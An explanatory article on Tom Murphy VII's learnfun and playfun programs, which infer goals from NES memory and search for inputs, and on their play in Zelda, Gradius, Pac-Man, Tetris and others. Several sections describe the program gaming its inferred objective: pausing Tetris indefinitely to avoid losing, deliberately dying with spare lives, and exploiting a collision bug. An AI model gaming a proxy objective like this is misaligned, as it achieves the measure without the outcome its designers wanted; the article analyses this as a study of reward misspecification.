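# Tom Murphy VII's later learnfun and playfun videos: how the program fared on other NES games

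## How the programs infer a goal from memory and play for it

Learnfun and playfun are two programs that play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), an 8-bit home console from the 1980s. Programmer Tom Murphy VII published them in April 2013. Learnfun takes a short recording of a person playing and derives objective functions from it, which are rules for deciding which of two game states is further along. Playfun then searches for button presses that make progress under those rules. Neither program contains a description of any particular game. Murphy ran them on Super Mario Bros., Pac-Man, Tetris and a dinosaur coloring program, and their play ranged from superhuman dodging to badly stacked blocks.

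Murphy described the method in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), a paper for SIGBOVIK, an April 1 conference that mostly publishes joke research. The paper has plenty of jokes, but the programs are real and the source code is public.

Three videos show the results. The first accompanied the paper and was online by 11 April 2013, when Boing Boing's *Solving classic NES games computationally* (2013) covered it. On 17 August, Murphy, who signs his code "Tom 7", wrote in the README file, *Learnfun & Playfun* (Tom 7, 2013), that the second would be up soon. By 20 August, Going To Maine (2013), in *l2p, AI*, had posted it to the community site MetaFilter. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *NES-game playing AI [video link and AI-boxing-related comment]* gives its title as "NES AI Learnfun & Playfun, ep. 2: Zelda, Punch-Out, stocks, etc." Scimeca,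 in *‘Playfun’ is an artificial intelligence that kicks butt at old Nintendo games*, counts three videos and lists Gradius among the games, but gives neither a date nor a title for the third.

Murphy also presented the programs at the 2013 Strange Loop conference in St. Louis. In the abstract for *Learnfun and Playfun*, he wrote that the approach "works on dozens of games without modification", many more than the seven in the paper. "Works" probably means something closer to "runs", since he also promised new results, some of them "hilariously bad".

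Murphy gave learnfun a recording of himself playing, plus one general assumption about numbers that go up, and learnfun picked out the numbers. Scimeca's article for the Daily Dot is therefore also wrong to say that he defined for playfun what it means to win each game. Murphy did not check whether the score was among the values learnfun had picked for Super Mario Bros., because he didn't want to be tempted to tune the learning to one game. People who build tools for speedruns immediately saw how this differed from BisqBot, an earlier program that got further in Super Mario Bros. As Patashu pointed out in *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, somebody had to tell BisqBot that moving right, power-ups and warp pipes are good and that dying is bad.

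### What the memory holds

The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. Because space was so limited, programmers usually kept each fact about a game at one fixed location throughout play. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world and a third the current level. Learnfun reads only these 2,048 bytes and ignores the picture, the sound and the console's separate graphics memory.

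Murphy ran the games in FCEUX, an emulator that imitates the console's hardware on an ordinary computer. The method depends on two of its properties. Emulation is deterministic, so the same button presses from the same starting point always produce the same result. The emulator can also save the machine's complete state and restore it later, so a program can try some button presses, see how the memory changed, and return to the saved state. The "time travel" in the paper's full title refers to this ability.

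The programs are based on the assumption that winning always consists of some value going up. Murphy noted that this is too naive even for Mario if each byte is considered separately, because the level number falls from 4 to 1 when the player advances from World 1-4 to World 2-1. The programs therefore use a lexicographic ordering, which works like alphabetical order. It compares two states on the first memory location in a list and moves to the next location only if there is a tie. Under the list ⟨world, level⟩, 2-1 comes after 1-4 because its world number is higher. The same method handles a score too big for one byte, and it can combine unrelated bytes, such as the world, the level, the screen within the level and Mario's position on that screen.

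### How learnfun builds an ordering

Learnfun works from a series of memory snapshots, one for each moment of the recording. It looks for a list of locations with three properties, which the paper defines exactly.

A list is *valid* if no snapshot ranks below the one before it. It is *tight* if, for every location on it, the value there rises at least once from one snapshot to the next while the values at all earlier locations in the list stay the same. It is *maximal* if adding any other location to the end would make it invalid or no longer tight. Tightness matters in practice because most of the 2,048 bytes never change during a short recording, and a byte that never changes can go anywhere in a list without making it invalid. Without the tightness rule, learnfun would produce huge numbers of long lists that all rank the snapshots identically.

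The procedure for building a list is short:

1. Start with an empty list. Every pair of neighboring snapshots ties on it.
2. Find the neighboring pairs that tie on the list so far. The list has already settled all the others.
3. Among the unused locations, discard any whose value falls within one of the tied pairs.
4. Of the locations left, keep those whose value rises within at least one tied pair.
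5. If none remain, stop. Otherwise pick one at random, add it to the end of the list and go back to step 2.

A made-up game with four bytes and four moments of play is enough to see what this does.

| Byte | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (level) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B (position) | 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| C (clock) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| D (enemy health) | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

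With an empty list, all three neighboring pairs tie, so the value at the first location must never decrease. That rules out D and also B, which drops from 7 to 2 when the new level puts the player back near the left edge, leaving A and C.

If learnfun picks A, moments 1 and 2 still tie, since the level is 0 in both, and so do moments 3 and 4. B rises within both pairs (3 to 7, then 2 to 5), and its one fall no longer matters because A already ranks moment 3 above moment 2. So learnfun can add B. The values at the four moments are now (0,3), (0,7), (1,2) and (1,5), each higher than the last. No ties remain, so the list is finished. (A,B) is valid, tight and maximal, and it also matches what a person would call progress in this game, which is getting to the next level and, within a level, moving right.

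If learnfun had picked C, the clock, first, it would have stopped there. The clock rises at every step, so no pair ties, and C alone is a complete ordering, as valid as (A,B). The only other possible outcome is (A,C), the level followed by the clock.

D never enters the list. It can't come first, because it falls. Placed after A, it would keep the ordering valid, since it falls from 9 to 6 only when the level changes, and A already decides that comparison. But within the tied pairs D stays constant, at 9 and then at 6, so it never rises and the tightness rule excludes it. In any recording, a byte that only goes down is likewise excluded from every position in the list. In a fighting game, the drop from 9 to 6 could be the best thing the player did, but learnfun couldn't represent it.

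Murphy knew about this gap and suggested closing it by letting each memory location have its own direction, up or down. But he also saw that this would make the orderings weaker evidence of the player's goal, because almost any short recording would then fit some ordering.

### Slices and weights

One ordering is not enough, because the random choice in step 5 can pick something nearly useless, such as the high byte of a score that changes only once in the recording. Real play also includes setbacks. Mario sometimes walks left to get around an obstacle, so his position cannot be part of an ordering that is strictly valid over the whole recording, even though it is the best guide to progress in memory.

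Learnfun therefore runs the procedure many times, on different slices of the recording. It skips everything before the first button press, because memory holds meaningless values while a game starts up. Then it makes 50 orderings from the rest of the recording and three from each tenth of that. It makes more orderings from snapshots spaced 100, 250 and 1,000 frames apart (the NES shows about 60 frames a second), with staggered starting points. The spaced snapshots should catch things that grow slowly, without the noise of individual jumps and retreats.

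Murphy's graphs for a 4,000-frame recording of Super Mario Bros. show how much the choice of frames affects an ordering. One ordering built from the full recording was poor even though it used 43 memory locations. It stayed flat for long stretches and climbed smoothly only between levels, when the game ignores the controller and some timer is probably counting. Orderings from single tenths of the recording rose nicely within their own tenth, but many dropped back to zero around frame 3,100, when Mario reached World 1-2. Orderings from every hundredth frame, which Murphy judged the best by eye, were jittery from moment to moment but climbed well overall.

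Each ordering then gets a weight. Learnfun collects every combination of values that the ordering's locations took on during the recording, sorts them from lowest to highest and removes duplicates. Call the result V. The value fraction of a snapshot M is its place in that sorted list, counting from zero, divided by the length of the list:

VF(M) = i / |V|

The weight is the sum of the changes in value fraction from each snapshot to the next. In that sum every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel, and only the two ends are left:

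weight = VF(last snapshot) − VF(first snapshot)

If the result is negative, learnfun sets it to zero, which switches the ordering off. (Murphy's first code got the starting term wrong, and fixing it improved the play enormously.)

In the example, (A,B) tracks real progress and has four distinct combinations, so its value fractions are 0, 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4, and its weight is 3/4 − 0 = 3/4. C is a ticking clock whose sorted list is 10, 11, 12, 13, so it has the same value fractions and the same weight.

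A value that rises at every snapshot has a weight just under 1, the most any ordering can have, so a steady clock always ends up at or near the top, even with a longer recording. Coarse measures of real progress get lower weights. An ordering that took on only two values, level 1 and then level 2, could not weigh more than 1/2, however much reaching level 2 mattered to the player. The formula also uses only ranks, so the size of a change doesn't affect the weight, a property that Murphy called questionable.

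In practice, clocks do get into the orderings. The first byte of a frame counter passes 255 and restarts after a little over four seconds, but a second byte usually goes up each time this happens, so the ordering ⟨second byte, first byte⟩ hardly ever falls. Murphy found what looked like frame counters among the objective functions for Tetris, rising perfectly smoothly from start to finish. Patashu suggested detecting values that rise no matter what the player does and steadily reducing their weight, but then noticed a problem. Some of those values may stop rising when the character is dying, which would give the search exactly the information it needs, and this would never show up in a recording with few deaths.

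### How playfun searches

Playfun starts with the objective functions, their weights and a stock of button presses. Murphy's first attempt did not use this stock. At every frame, it tried all 256 combinations of the controller's eight buttons and kept the one that scored best. Mario twitched in place at most, because one frame of input rarely changes anything on the next frame and most combinations are ones no player would use.

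Learnfun also cuts the button presses in the training recording into 10-frame chunks, each about a sixth of a second long. Murphy calls these motifs, and gives more weight to those that occur more often in the recording. In a Mario recording, the common ones amount to "hold right" and "hold right and jump". Playfun therefore gets its moves from the human player's recording, as well as its goal. Those moves include pressing Start if the player did, which is how playfun came to pause games.

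Picking the best motif at each step was still not good enough. Clearing a high pipe requires holding the jump button for 40 or 50 frames, which takes several suitable motifs in a row. Mario can also be partway through a jump that is too short, and certain to fall, while every value in memory still looks fine. Playfun therefore looks further ahead by keeping 40 "futures", each a candidate sequence of upcoming button presses 50 to 800 frames long (under a second to about 13 seconds). At the start, these are motifs strung together at random.

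Each round of the search chooses the inputs for the next 10 frames. Playfun cuts the first 10 frames off every future to use as candidate moves, replacing duplicates with random motifs. It plays each candidate in the emulator, saves the state, and plays the rest of each of the 40 futures from that saved state. It then uses the weighted objective functions to compare the memory at the end of each future with the memory at the start of the round.

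A candidate's score counts only the futures that turned out well. Because the game is deterministic, playfun can repeat a good future exactly from its stored inputs, so the bad ones don't matter. Playfun permanently adds the candidate with the best score to its playthrough. It also scores each future by totaling its results over all the candidates, including the bad ones. It then discards the five worst futures and replaces another seven with altered copies of the best one. To alter a copy, playfun replaces the second half with a new one, and one time in seven it also swaps the copy's buttons for their opposites, such as left for right and up for down. As the game goes on, playfun gives more weight to motifs that seem to be helping.

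A clock among the objective functions distorts the choice between candidates less than its weight would suggest. The program runs every candidate through the same futures for the same number of frames, so a pure clock adds about the same amount to each score and mostly cancels out when the program compares them. It still makes a future in which nothing happens score as a small gain.

Playfun also backtracks periodically. It returns to a saved point, typically several hundred frames earlier, and tries replacements for everything it has done since. Some replacements are random, and others are the old sequence with buttons swapped, blanked out or cut. Playfun uses a replacement only if it scores better than the original on the objective functions.

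This process is slow. Murphy reported that a high-end desktop computer took about an hour to produce 1,000 frames of output, or 16 seconds of play. Each round tests 40 candidates against 40 futures, which makes 1,600 playthroughs. If the futures average 425 frames, the middle of their range, a round requires 680,000 emulated frames. At half a millisecond per frame, that is 340 seconds of computing, or a little under half a minute when split among the 12 processes Murphy's computer could run at once. Producing 1,000 frames takes 100 rounds, or a little under 50 minutes, which is close to Murphy's figure.

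### Whether the settings changed

Murphy chose the numbers 40, 10, 5, 7 and 800 by hand, and in the paper he calls each one "a scarlet letter of personal shame". He arrived at the search settings while working on Super Mario Bros., where one awkward stretch of World 1-2 took him about six weekends. At least one setting depends on knowing the game, because the search can't avoid death properly unless its longest futures outlast the gap between Mario's death and his reappearance.

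For the paper's six other games, Murphy kept all the settings he had used for Mario. Each result comes from the program's first run on a short recording of his own play, and the paper documents every game he tried, including those where the program did badly. The good results therefore did not come from tuning the program to each game. A bad result could come either from flawed objective functions or from search settings that didn't suit the game.

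It is less clear what settings Murphy used for the later videos. In April, according to the README in *TASBOT* (Tom 7, 2013), anyone who wanted to run a new game had to edit the source code to name it. By August, they could use a small configuration file instead. The August README says the programs can play "easy" games with no customization, and its instructions use Zelda as the example without any special adjustment. The one optional step is to edit the recording so that Start appears for a single frame, which keeps playfun from learning to pause. Murphy leaves readers to decide whether that is cheating. The August README and the phrase "without modification" in the Strange Loop abstract suggest that he mostly ran the later games on Mario's settings.

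Neither the README nor the abstract lists the settings for any particular run, but a remark in the README suggests that some runs may have been slower than the paper's rate. According to the README, playfun often ran for many days to produce a few minutes of play. At the paper's rate, five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames, would take 18 hours. The README may be loosely worded, or Murphy may have increased the number of futures, as he had once before, when he raised it to 50 for a long run of Super Mario Bros. while he was away on a trip.

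## Zelda and Punch-Out!!: games where progress is not a rising number

In his second video, Murphy runs the programs on games with fewer obvious numbers to raise. Viewers in Going To Maine's MetaFilter thread commented on particular moments as they watched. Their comments are the best written record of the footage. Most of the viewers were laughing, so they noted playfun's mistakes more often than its progress.

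The "stocks" in the video's title apparently refers to a comic sketch, perhaps about an imaginary trading program, and not to another game or a run of learnfun on share prices. One viewer enjoyed "the re-creation of stockbrokering", another asked for a download link for "douchetrade 3.1", and a third liked the way Murphy acted out the program's quirks with props. None of them explained what the sketch was meant to illustrate.

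### The name screen

In *The Legend of Zelda*, the trouble started at the name screen, before play began. "Oh god, the name screen in Zelda," one viewer wrote in the thread. "I'm dying already." According to Nintendo's manual, the player presses START on the title screen to reach the file selection screen, uses SELECT to move to the name registration option, and presses START again. After entering a name, the player uses SELECT to move to REGISTER END and presses START, and can then choose a file and begin the game.

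The viewer didn't describe what playfun did on this screen, but Tetris is a close comparison. It opens with several menus for choosing the type of game and the music. Murphy reported that playfun kept entering the menu and jumping back to the title screen, so it took several seconds to start a game. This happened because Murphy had pressed START to get through the menus, so START was among the motifs.

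Menus affect the objective functions too. They took up about the first fifth of the Tetris recording, and the objective functions look very different in that part of Murphy's graph than in the rest. About six of the thirty orderings that learnfun built from single tenths of the recording therefore came from menus alone. Some of these may have received little or no weight, since the weight depends on the whole recording. But learnfun cannot tell menus from play, and a Zelda recording that began with registering a name would have had the same problem.

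Playfun's search can also make it harder to get past Zelda's name screen. When playfun swaps the buttons in a future for their opposites, it treats START and SELECT as a pair. On the name screen, START confirms a choice and SELECT moves between choices, so a swap can turn a sequence that would have started the game into one that only moves the cursor.

Murphy wanted to solve what he called the start button problem, but he didn't feel good about banning the button. His August README includes an optional edit to the recording, which looks like the compromise he settled on.

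### A map without a forward direction

Playfun seems to have eventually got past the name screen. Another viewer wrote, "Playfun gets stabbier and stabbier." The comment doesn't name a game, but Zelda is the obvious candidate because its hero, Link, fights with a sword. Link starts without one, and an old man in a nearby cave offers him a wooden sword, according to *It's Dangerous to Go Alone*, a University of Toronto Mississauga exhibit on the series. If the viewer was writing about Link, playfun had probably reached that cave, but nothing in the thread shows that it got further. Scimeca called the Zelda run an "epic fail".

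Playfun gives extra weight to motifs that seem to be helping, which could explain why the stabbing increased. If the rising value is really a clock, whatever buttons playfun happens to be pressing get the credit. Murphy had seen one motif's weight run out of control during development, so he set an upper limit. But the limit applies to each motif separately, and a recording with a lot of sword fighting would contain many different motifs that press the sword button.

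Stabbing may also have been rewarded, since defeated enemies in Zelda often drop money, and the amount Link carries goes up until he spends it. *Game Mechanic Alignment Theory and Discovery* (2021) found a similar attraction to fighting in a much simpler game, also called Zelda, where the player has to collect a key and unlock a door while monsters wander around. Collecting the key and unlocking the door were the two most rewarding actions, but of the four agents compared, the one that used greedy search still seemed "heavily motivated to slay monsters". That agent did not have to infer its goal from a recording, so a badly inferred goal can't explain its preference. Playfun looks at most 13 seconds ahead, which is very little in a game like Zelda, and it might have spent its time stabbing things even with good objective functions.

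Learnfun's objective functions for Zelda were probably not good. According to MobyGames' *The Legend of Zelda* entry, Link can freely explore an overworld of separate screens. He must find the hidden entrances to eight dungeons and reassemble the Triforce, a broken relic, before he can reach the villain, Ganon. Moving right is nearly always progress in Super Mario Bros., but a Zelda player may make progress by going right, then up, then back left.

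To see what learnfun can get from this sort of movement, suppose a map is 16 screens wide, the game numbers the screens row by row from the top left, and one byte holds the current screen's number. Moving right adds 1 to the byte, and moving up subtracts 16. The player starts on screen 100, goes up to 84, right to 85, down to 101, and left back to 100.

The first move lowers the byte, so the byte can't come first in an ordering built from the whole recording. Zelda also has no equivalent of Mario's level number to put ahead of it, because no value has to rise when Link walks onto the next screen.

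Learnfun could still pick up the byte from a slice of the recording that covers only the moves from 84 to 85 to 101. The weight then depends on where the player happened to stop:

| Last screen in the recording | Screens visited, in numerical order | Value fraction, first and last | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 84, 85, 100 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0 (negative, so switched off) |
| 101 | 84, 85, 100, 101 | 2/4 and 3/4 | 1/4 |
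| 100 | 84, 85, 100, 101 | 2/4 and 2/4 | 0 |

If the recording stops on screen 101, learnfun produces an objective function that favors screens further down the map, and further right within a row. If it stops one screen earlier or later, the function gives no weight to the byte that stores the screen number. In either case, the function doesn't reflect the player's reason for walking around.

Scimeca attributed the failure to victory conditions that are "not as easily expressed in numbers" as those of Gradius, which keeps score. This is only partly right, because Tetris also keeps score and playfun was terrible at it. Zelda also has a good number for progress, the count of Triforce pieces, but it would stay at zero throughout a short recording in which the player doesn't finish a dungeon, so the tightness rule would exclude it.

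A longer or more skillful recording might help a little. When someone on the speedrunners' forum asked about training the programs on a record-breaking Mario run, Patashu doubted it would work better than any other good recording. In Zelda, a recording that included a finished dungeon would at least make the Triforce count rise once. But playfun would then have to find a dungeon and nearly finish it before any future raised the count again.

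The method can still work in a game without a direction to follow. Murphy was surprised that it worked on Bubble Bobble, where two small dinosaurs clear monsters out of single-screen caves, because that game has no "obvious spatial gradient" either. Clearing a screen takes the player straight to the next level, and that reward is probably close enough for some of playfun's futures to reach. The first piece of the Triforce is almost certainly too far ahead for any of them.

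### Boxing and karate

There is even less evidence about Punch-Out!!, a boxing game. The only clear reference in the MetaFilter thread is one viewer's regret that "Fistin' Honda" went by without comment. This must be a pun on Piston Honda, who appears among the game's boxers in Set Side B's *“Beating” Super Mario Bros By (Virtually) Swapping Cartridges*. He is the third opponent, so if playfun reached him by itself, it had already won two fights, but the viewer may equally have been watching Murphy's own play. Nobody in the thread mentioned who won, and Scimeca didn't discuss the game.

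Murphy's paper covers a similar game, The Karate Kid, in detail. The game begins with a tournament against four opponents, and Murphy recorded 1,644 frames, about 27 seconds, in which he fought the first two. The player's main aim is to lower the opponent's health, but learnfun can only follow bytes that go up, so playfun fought oddly. It used up its powerful Crane Kicks right away on the weakest opponents, sometimes faced the wrong way, threw punches when nobody was near, and took little care to avoid damage.

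Playfun still reached the final opponent, further than Murphy had got in the recording. During that fight, both fighters' health hit zero at the same moment. The game awards ties to the opponent, so playfun ended up back at the title screen. Murphy called the result "not impressive at all".

Playfun won three fights without any credit for hurting opponents, possibly because the fights were short, though Murphy didn't propose this explanation. It beat two opponents within 1,644 frames, an average of at most 822 each, and its longest futures last 800. From early in a fight, some futures would therefore have reached the end. If any byte in the objective functions went up when the next opponent appeared, a future that won the fight would score better than one that didn't. Playfun could then find a winning series of kicks even if no single kick raised the score.

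The same explanation would account for the wasted moves. These objective functions don't penalize a punch at empty air, and they don't reward saving a Crane Kick for the final when it is more than 13 seconds away.

Applying any of this to Punch-Out!! is guesswork. The opponent's health falls there too, so learnfun would have missed the most direct measure of success, and a fight that lasts several minutes would be much too long for one future to cover. But Punch-Out!! also keeps a points total that goes up as punches land, which learnfun can use. Some fights can also end very quickly with the right timing. According to Set Side B, the minimum number of punches needed to win is one against Glass Joe, the first boxer, and in the rematches against Piston Honda and Bald Bull. Playfun should be good at finding that kind of timing because it can try a punch, restore the saved state and try again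 a moment later. It would probably have done at least as well at Punch-Out!! as at The Karate Kid.

### Letting a byte count down

Murphy proposed giving each memory location its own direction, using The Karate Kid as his example. An ordering would become a list of pairs (L, <), where L is a memory location and < is a rule for comparing its values. For an opponent's health, lower would be better. Another rule could allow negative values by treating the byte as a signed number, which is how Murphy believed Super Mario Bros. stores Mario's velocity.

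In the made-up four-byte game from earlier, this change would make byte D usable. D is the enemy's health, which went 9, 9, 6, 6. If lower values count as better, D never gets worse and improves once, so it could come first in a list. The first two moments would still tie on D, as would the last two, but byte B, the position, rises within each pair and would break the ties. The resulting ordering would put hurting the enemy first and moving right second.

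Murphy thought this was "a great avenue", but he worried that almost any short recording would then fit some ordering. This would be overfitting, which means fitting chance features of a small set of examples instead of the pattern behind them. Some of learnfun's orderings use only every thousandth frame, and his 1,644-frame recording of The Karate Kid contains at most two such frames. Under the existing rule, any byte that went up between them can already start an ordering, whatever it stands for, and the new rule would extend this to any byte that went down.

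Fighting games have an extra problem because both fighters lose health. If Murphy took a few hits while recording, his own falling health would fit a "lower is better" rule as well as his opponent's. Learnfun would have no way to distinguish the two, and playfun might use an objective function that rewarded taking hits.

Learnfun's existing rule already finds objectives where there are none. Color a Dinosaur is a program for small children in which the player colors in parts of a dinosaur picture. Murphy could see no objective in it even for a human player, and said, "There's no way to go wrong in this game". Playfun colored two dinosaurs, more or less at random. Learnfun has no way to report that a game lacks an objective. As long as some byte in memory keeps rising, it builds weighted orderings, and playfun searches for button presses that raise them.

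## Gradius and the games where losing a life looked harmless

Gradius is a side-scrolling shooter in which the player's spaceship dodges enemies and bullets. It keeps score, so learnfun had an obvious rising number to find. Scimeca noticed that playfun let the ship die when bullets trapped it, until only one life remained. After that, playfun played very well, though Scimeca doesn't say how far it got.

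Playfun uses the same objective functions and the same search on the last life as on the first, so it could not do what Murphy describes when he says it "apparently then understands what's at stake". Its play probably changes because the game responds differently to the last death. If lives remain, the player is soon back in action with the score intact. After the last one, the game ends, and sooner or later the score, the level and most other values reset.

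A single run is weak evidence, since the ship's last life could have been its best by luck. But Murphy described the same pattern in Bubble Bobble. Early in that run, playfun's dinosaur, Bub, mostly hid in the bottom-left corner and wasted his lives. Murphy had seen this in other games that bring the player back quickly, where dying "just looks like a fast way of warping to the corner".

On his last life Bub became careful, partly by pausing the game. Over the run he went from hiding to jumping around the level and bouncing on his own bubbles. He could trap nearby monsters in bubbles and pop them at the same moment, even while facing away, which Murphy hadn't known was possible. Bub narrowly escaped a ghostlike enemy on level 4 and reached level 5. Murphy ended the search there, so Bub might have gone further. Murphy's own recording stops at the start of level 4.

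### What a lost life costs

Murphy had listed the number of lives among the values that might go up as a player wins. But during play that number rises only when the player earns an extra life. If that doesn't happen in the recording, the tightness rule excludes the byte that stores the number of lives, so even a careful player's recording can give learnfun no evidence that staying alive matters.

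For example, suppose learnfun found two objective functions in a made-up game, ⟨level, position⟩ with a weight of 0.4 and ⟨score⟩ with a weight of 0.6. Suppose also that a future's result is the weight of the functions that rose minus the weight of those that fell. The character is standing in front of an obstacle on level 3, at position 40, with 500 points.

| What happens in the future | Level | Position | Score | Result |
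| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays in front of the obstacle | 3 | 40 | 500 | 0 |
| Dies with lives to spare, restarts at position 30 and earns 10 points | 3 | 35 | 510 | 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 |
| Dies on the last life and returns to the title screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 − 0.4 = −1 |

When the character has spare lives, dying scores better than standing still. Losing the last life is far worse, but it doesn't directly lower the score of the move that led to it, because playfun counts only the futures that turned out well. Instead, a future that could have earned points ends at the title screen and adds nothing, so on the last life the moves that keep the character alive are usually the only ones with any gains to count. Futures that end the game also get very low totals of their own, and playfun soon discards them. A future that loses only a spare life may stay in the pool and even be copied.

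Super Mario Bros. was the clearest example. Just after Mario had cleanly finished World 1-2 for the first time with the corrected weights, he jumped straight into World 1-3's first pit, which Murphy called trivial. Murphy believed this was the best future playfun had, because the fall set Mario back only one screen, lives weren't in the objective function, and the other futures were probably struggling to get anywhere. World 1-3 is full of difficult jumps, so Murphy thought it needed more than the 40 futures he was using. Mario had some success there in other attempts, but eventually killed himself too many times.

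A reader in the LessWrong thread *Wireheading :)* pointed out that the jump was a good idea according to the utility function the system had learned, but a bad one according to ours. A utility function rates how good each outcome is, and here it consisted of the weighted objective functions. On this account, the search worked correctly, and the fault was in the objectives it got from learnfun.

Murphy saw similar behavior in Hudson's Adventure Island. The hero, Master Higgins, bumped into rocks until his health was almost gone, then became careful. He also sometimes jumped into holes, probably for the same reason Mario did. Higgins beat several levels and reached a cave, where he lost his last life by jumping into a vibrating skull surrounded by fireballs.

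Playfun didn't always play its last life well. Sometimes it may have been too late to escape by the time the danger appeared in the futures it simulated. In other games, the return to the title screen may have been too far ahead to appear in those futures.

### Seeing past the restart

Death in these games takes a while. After Mario runs into a Goomba, a small walking enemy, most of the memory stays about the same until the game has shown the screen between lives and put him back at a checkpoint, so a future that ends before this point shows hardly any loss.

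This is why playfun's longest futures have to continue past the restart, though the shorter ones may not. If their lengths were spread evenly between 50 and 800 frames, and a game took 300 frames (five seconds) to bring the player back, a third of the futures would end before then, and the death would look like a few uneventful seconds.

Playfun had to look past the restart to judge a death, but that didn't guarantee that dying would look bad. Bubble Bobble brings the player back quickly, so playfun could easily look far enough ahead to find Bub back in his corner, ready to play. Patashu thought the program could beat simple NES platform games if it were more "death-averse" and looked a bit further ahead. Looking further ahead would help it detect the end of the game sooner, but with lives to spare it could also make dying more attractive, since the character would have more time to make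 up the lost ground.

An early version of playfun put more weight on avoiding death. Murphy tried several random continuations of each move, each 300 to 500 frames long, and judged the move by the worst of them. Mario then jumped cleanly over Goombas, but he dithered in front of medium-sized pits. He also had no reason to advance when only the worst result counted, because he could stay safe for a long time by waiting at the start of the level. Murphy therefore began to count the best result from a second set of continuations as well.

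Murphy dropped the worst-case part once playfun could store good futures and replay them. Replaying them protects Mario from accidents, but Murphy noted that ignoring the bad futures makes sense only if the objective function is reliable. If falling into a pit doesn't lower the score, playfun may select a future that includes the fall.

Backtracking has the same weakness because it relies on the same objective functions. If the jump into the pit scored well, backtracking could keep it.

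Murphy thought a recording of the player dying would help playfun in many ways, including working out how far ahead to look. He didn't add one because he wanted to keep learnfun's output simple.

Murphy had also found a possible warning sign that didn't depend on counting lives. He called it the "improvability" of the current state, meaning the fraction of replacements tried during backtracking that turn out better. When it was above 30%, Mario tended to be stuck or close to death, and when it was below 5% he was usually fine. The program calculated this number but didn't use it. Murphy suggested using it to decide how many futures to search or how far back to go. Ideally, he wrote, when Mario has so few options that he "contemplates suicide", the program should backtrack repeatedly, going further each time, until it finds a good future.

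A member of the speedrunners' forum proposed a different rule in Patashu's thread. The program would avoid memory states very similar to earlier ones, even if the score had gone up, unless it had gained a new ability. This might catch a restart, which puts the character back in a familiar place. It could also discourage harmless repetition, such as going back along a corridor in Pac-Man.

### Pac-Man and the last 13 dots

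Pac-Man has no timer, and Murphy thought a good planner could probably solve it with the score as its only objective. Playfun excelled at moves that took only a few seconds of planning. Around frame 6,700, Pac-Man slipped into the gap between two ghosts to touch a wall, came out unharmed, and then teased a third ghost before getting away. He also chased ghosts down corridors and turned straight toward them, and they changed direction just in time.

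These moves carried little risk, however daring they look, because playfun had already tested their outcomes in the emulator.

Playfun was much worse at eating dots. Pac-Man often turned around in the middle of a corridor or left nearby dots uneaten, which Murphy found hard to explain. This is possibly because playfun scores a future only by where it ends. A dot eaten in the first second counts no more than one eaten in the tenth, so eating it early doesn't raise the score, and playfun can delay again in the next round.

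Eventually Pac-Man got so far from the remaining dots that none of the futures the program simulated brought him near them. With nothing to pursue, he ran into ghosts and died on the first level with 13 dots left.

In the MetaFilter thread *A general technique for automating NES games* (2013), a commenter called RobotHero attributed much of playfun's odd behavior to how far ahead it can look. Dodging a ghost falls within that range, but completing a line in Tetris takes too long for playfun to detect the benefit of starting one.

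For Pac-Man, the number of futures probably matters as much as their length. Thirteen seconds is a long time in that maze for a player who knows where to go, but new futures are mostly random. Suppose the way to the nearest dot passes six junctions and a random future has a one-in-three chance of going the right way at each. The chance of getting all six right is 1 in 729, so 40 random futures have about a 5% chance of including one that reaches the dot. Playfun adds some new futures every round, and one of those might reach it, but the ghosts keep moving in the meantime.

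Making the futures longer would mostly add random wandering. Murphy thought the quality of play depended directly on how many states the program searched. He suggested arranging futures as a tree, with many continuations branching from a shared beginning, so the emulator would play that beginning only once. The program could then search many more futures in the same computing time.

### Stomping on an enemy from below

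Playfun's tendency to go near enemies also produced one of its best moves. In Super Mario Bros., Mario bounced off one Goomba and flew up toward the feet of another. He was moving too slowly to reach the platform above and was about to hit the second Goomba from below, which would normally hurt him.

But because of a bug, the game counts a stomp if Mario is moving downward when he touches an enemy, even if the enemy is above him. His jump peaked just before the Goomba hit him, so he was already falling. The game counted a stomp, and the extra bounce carried him up to the platform, which Murphy says he couldn't have reached otherwise.

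A commenter in *Wireheading :)* argued that playfun makes stupid moves and brilliant ones for the same reason. To find the brilliant move, it first had to do something that looks stupid to a person, like jumping at an enemy. This describes the search well, because it has no rule against touching enemies and will try almost anything.

In the emulator, the stomp left Mario alive and higher up, which would be progress both by the objective functions and to a human player. The jump into the pit killed him, an outcome that could be acceptable only by the objective functions.

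Playfun could therefore have kept the stomp and still avoided the pit if its objective functions had penalized actual deaths. Judging each move by its worst continuation, as Murphy's early version did, would probably have ruled out the stomp as well as the pit, because at least one of several random continuations from midair just below a Goomba was likely to end badly.

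## Pausing, stalling and what they show about inferred goals

Playfun could also avoid losing without any skill by pressing START to pause the game. It did this in two of the games in Murphy's paper, with very different results.

Murphy called playfun's placement of Tetris pieces "worse than random". Each piece earns a few points when it lands, so playfun probably counted stacking pieces quickly as progress, and packing them neatly gained nothing extra in the short run. Play improved slightly as the screen filled up, probably because some futures now reached the end of the game. Playfun still cleared no lines, and just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never unpaused.

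In Bubble Bobble, playfun paused when Bub was on his last life and in serious trouble. The game stayed paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds. Then playfun unpaused and Bub killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy later ended the run partly because playfun was pausing so much.

Murphy thought a paused game probably looks like modest progress because some values in memory, such as the current position in the music, keep rising. Frame counters can keep rising too, and learnfun tends to give such clocks high weights. Suppose clocks carry 0.2 of the total weight and functions that follow the score and level carry 0.8. As in the earlier example about lives, a future's result is the weight of the functions that rose minus the weight of those that fell.

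| What happens in the future | Clocks | Score and level | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The game stays paused | Rise | Stay the same | +0.2 |
| Play continues and the game ends | Rise | Reset to zero | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |
| Play continues and Bub kills some monsters | Rise | Rise | 0.2 + 0.8 = +1 |

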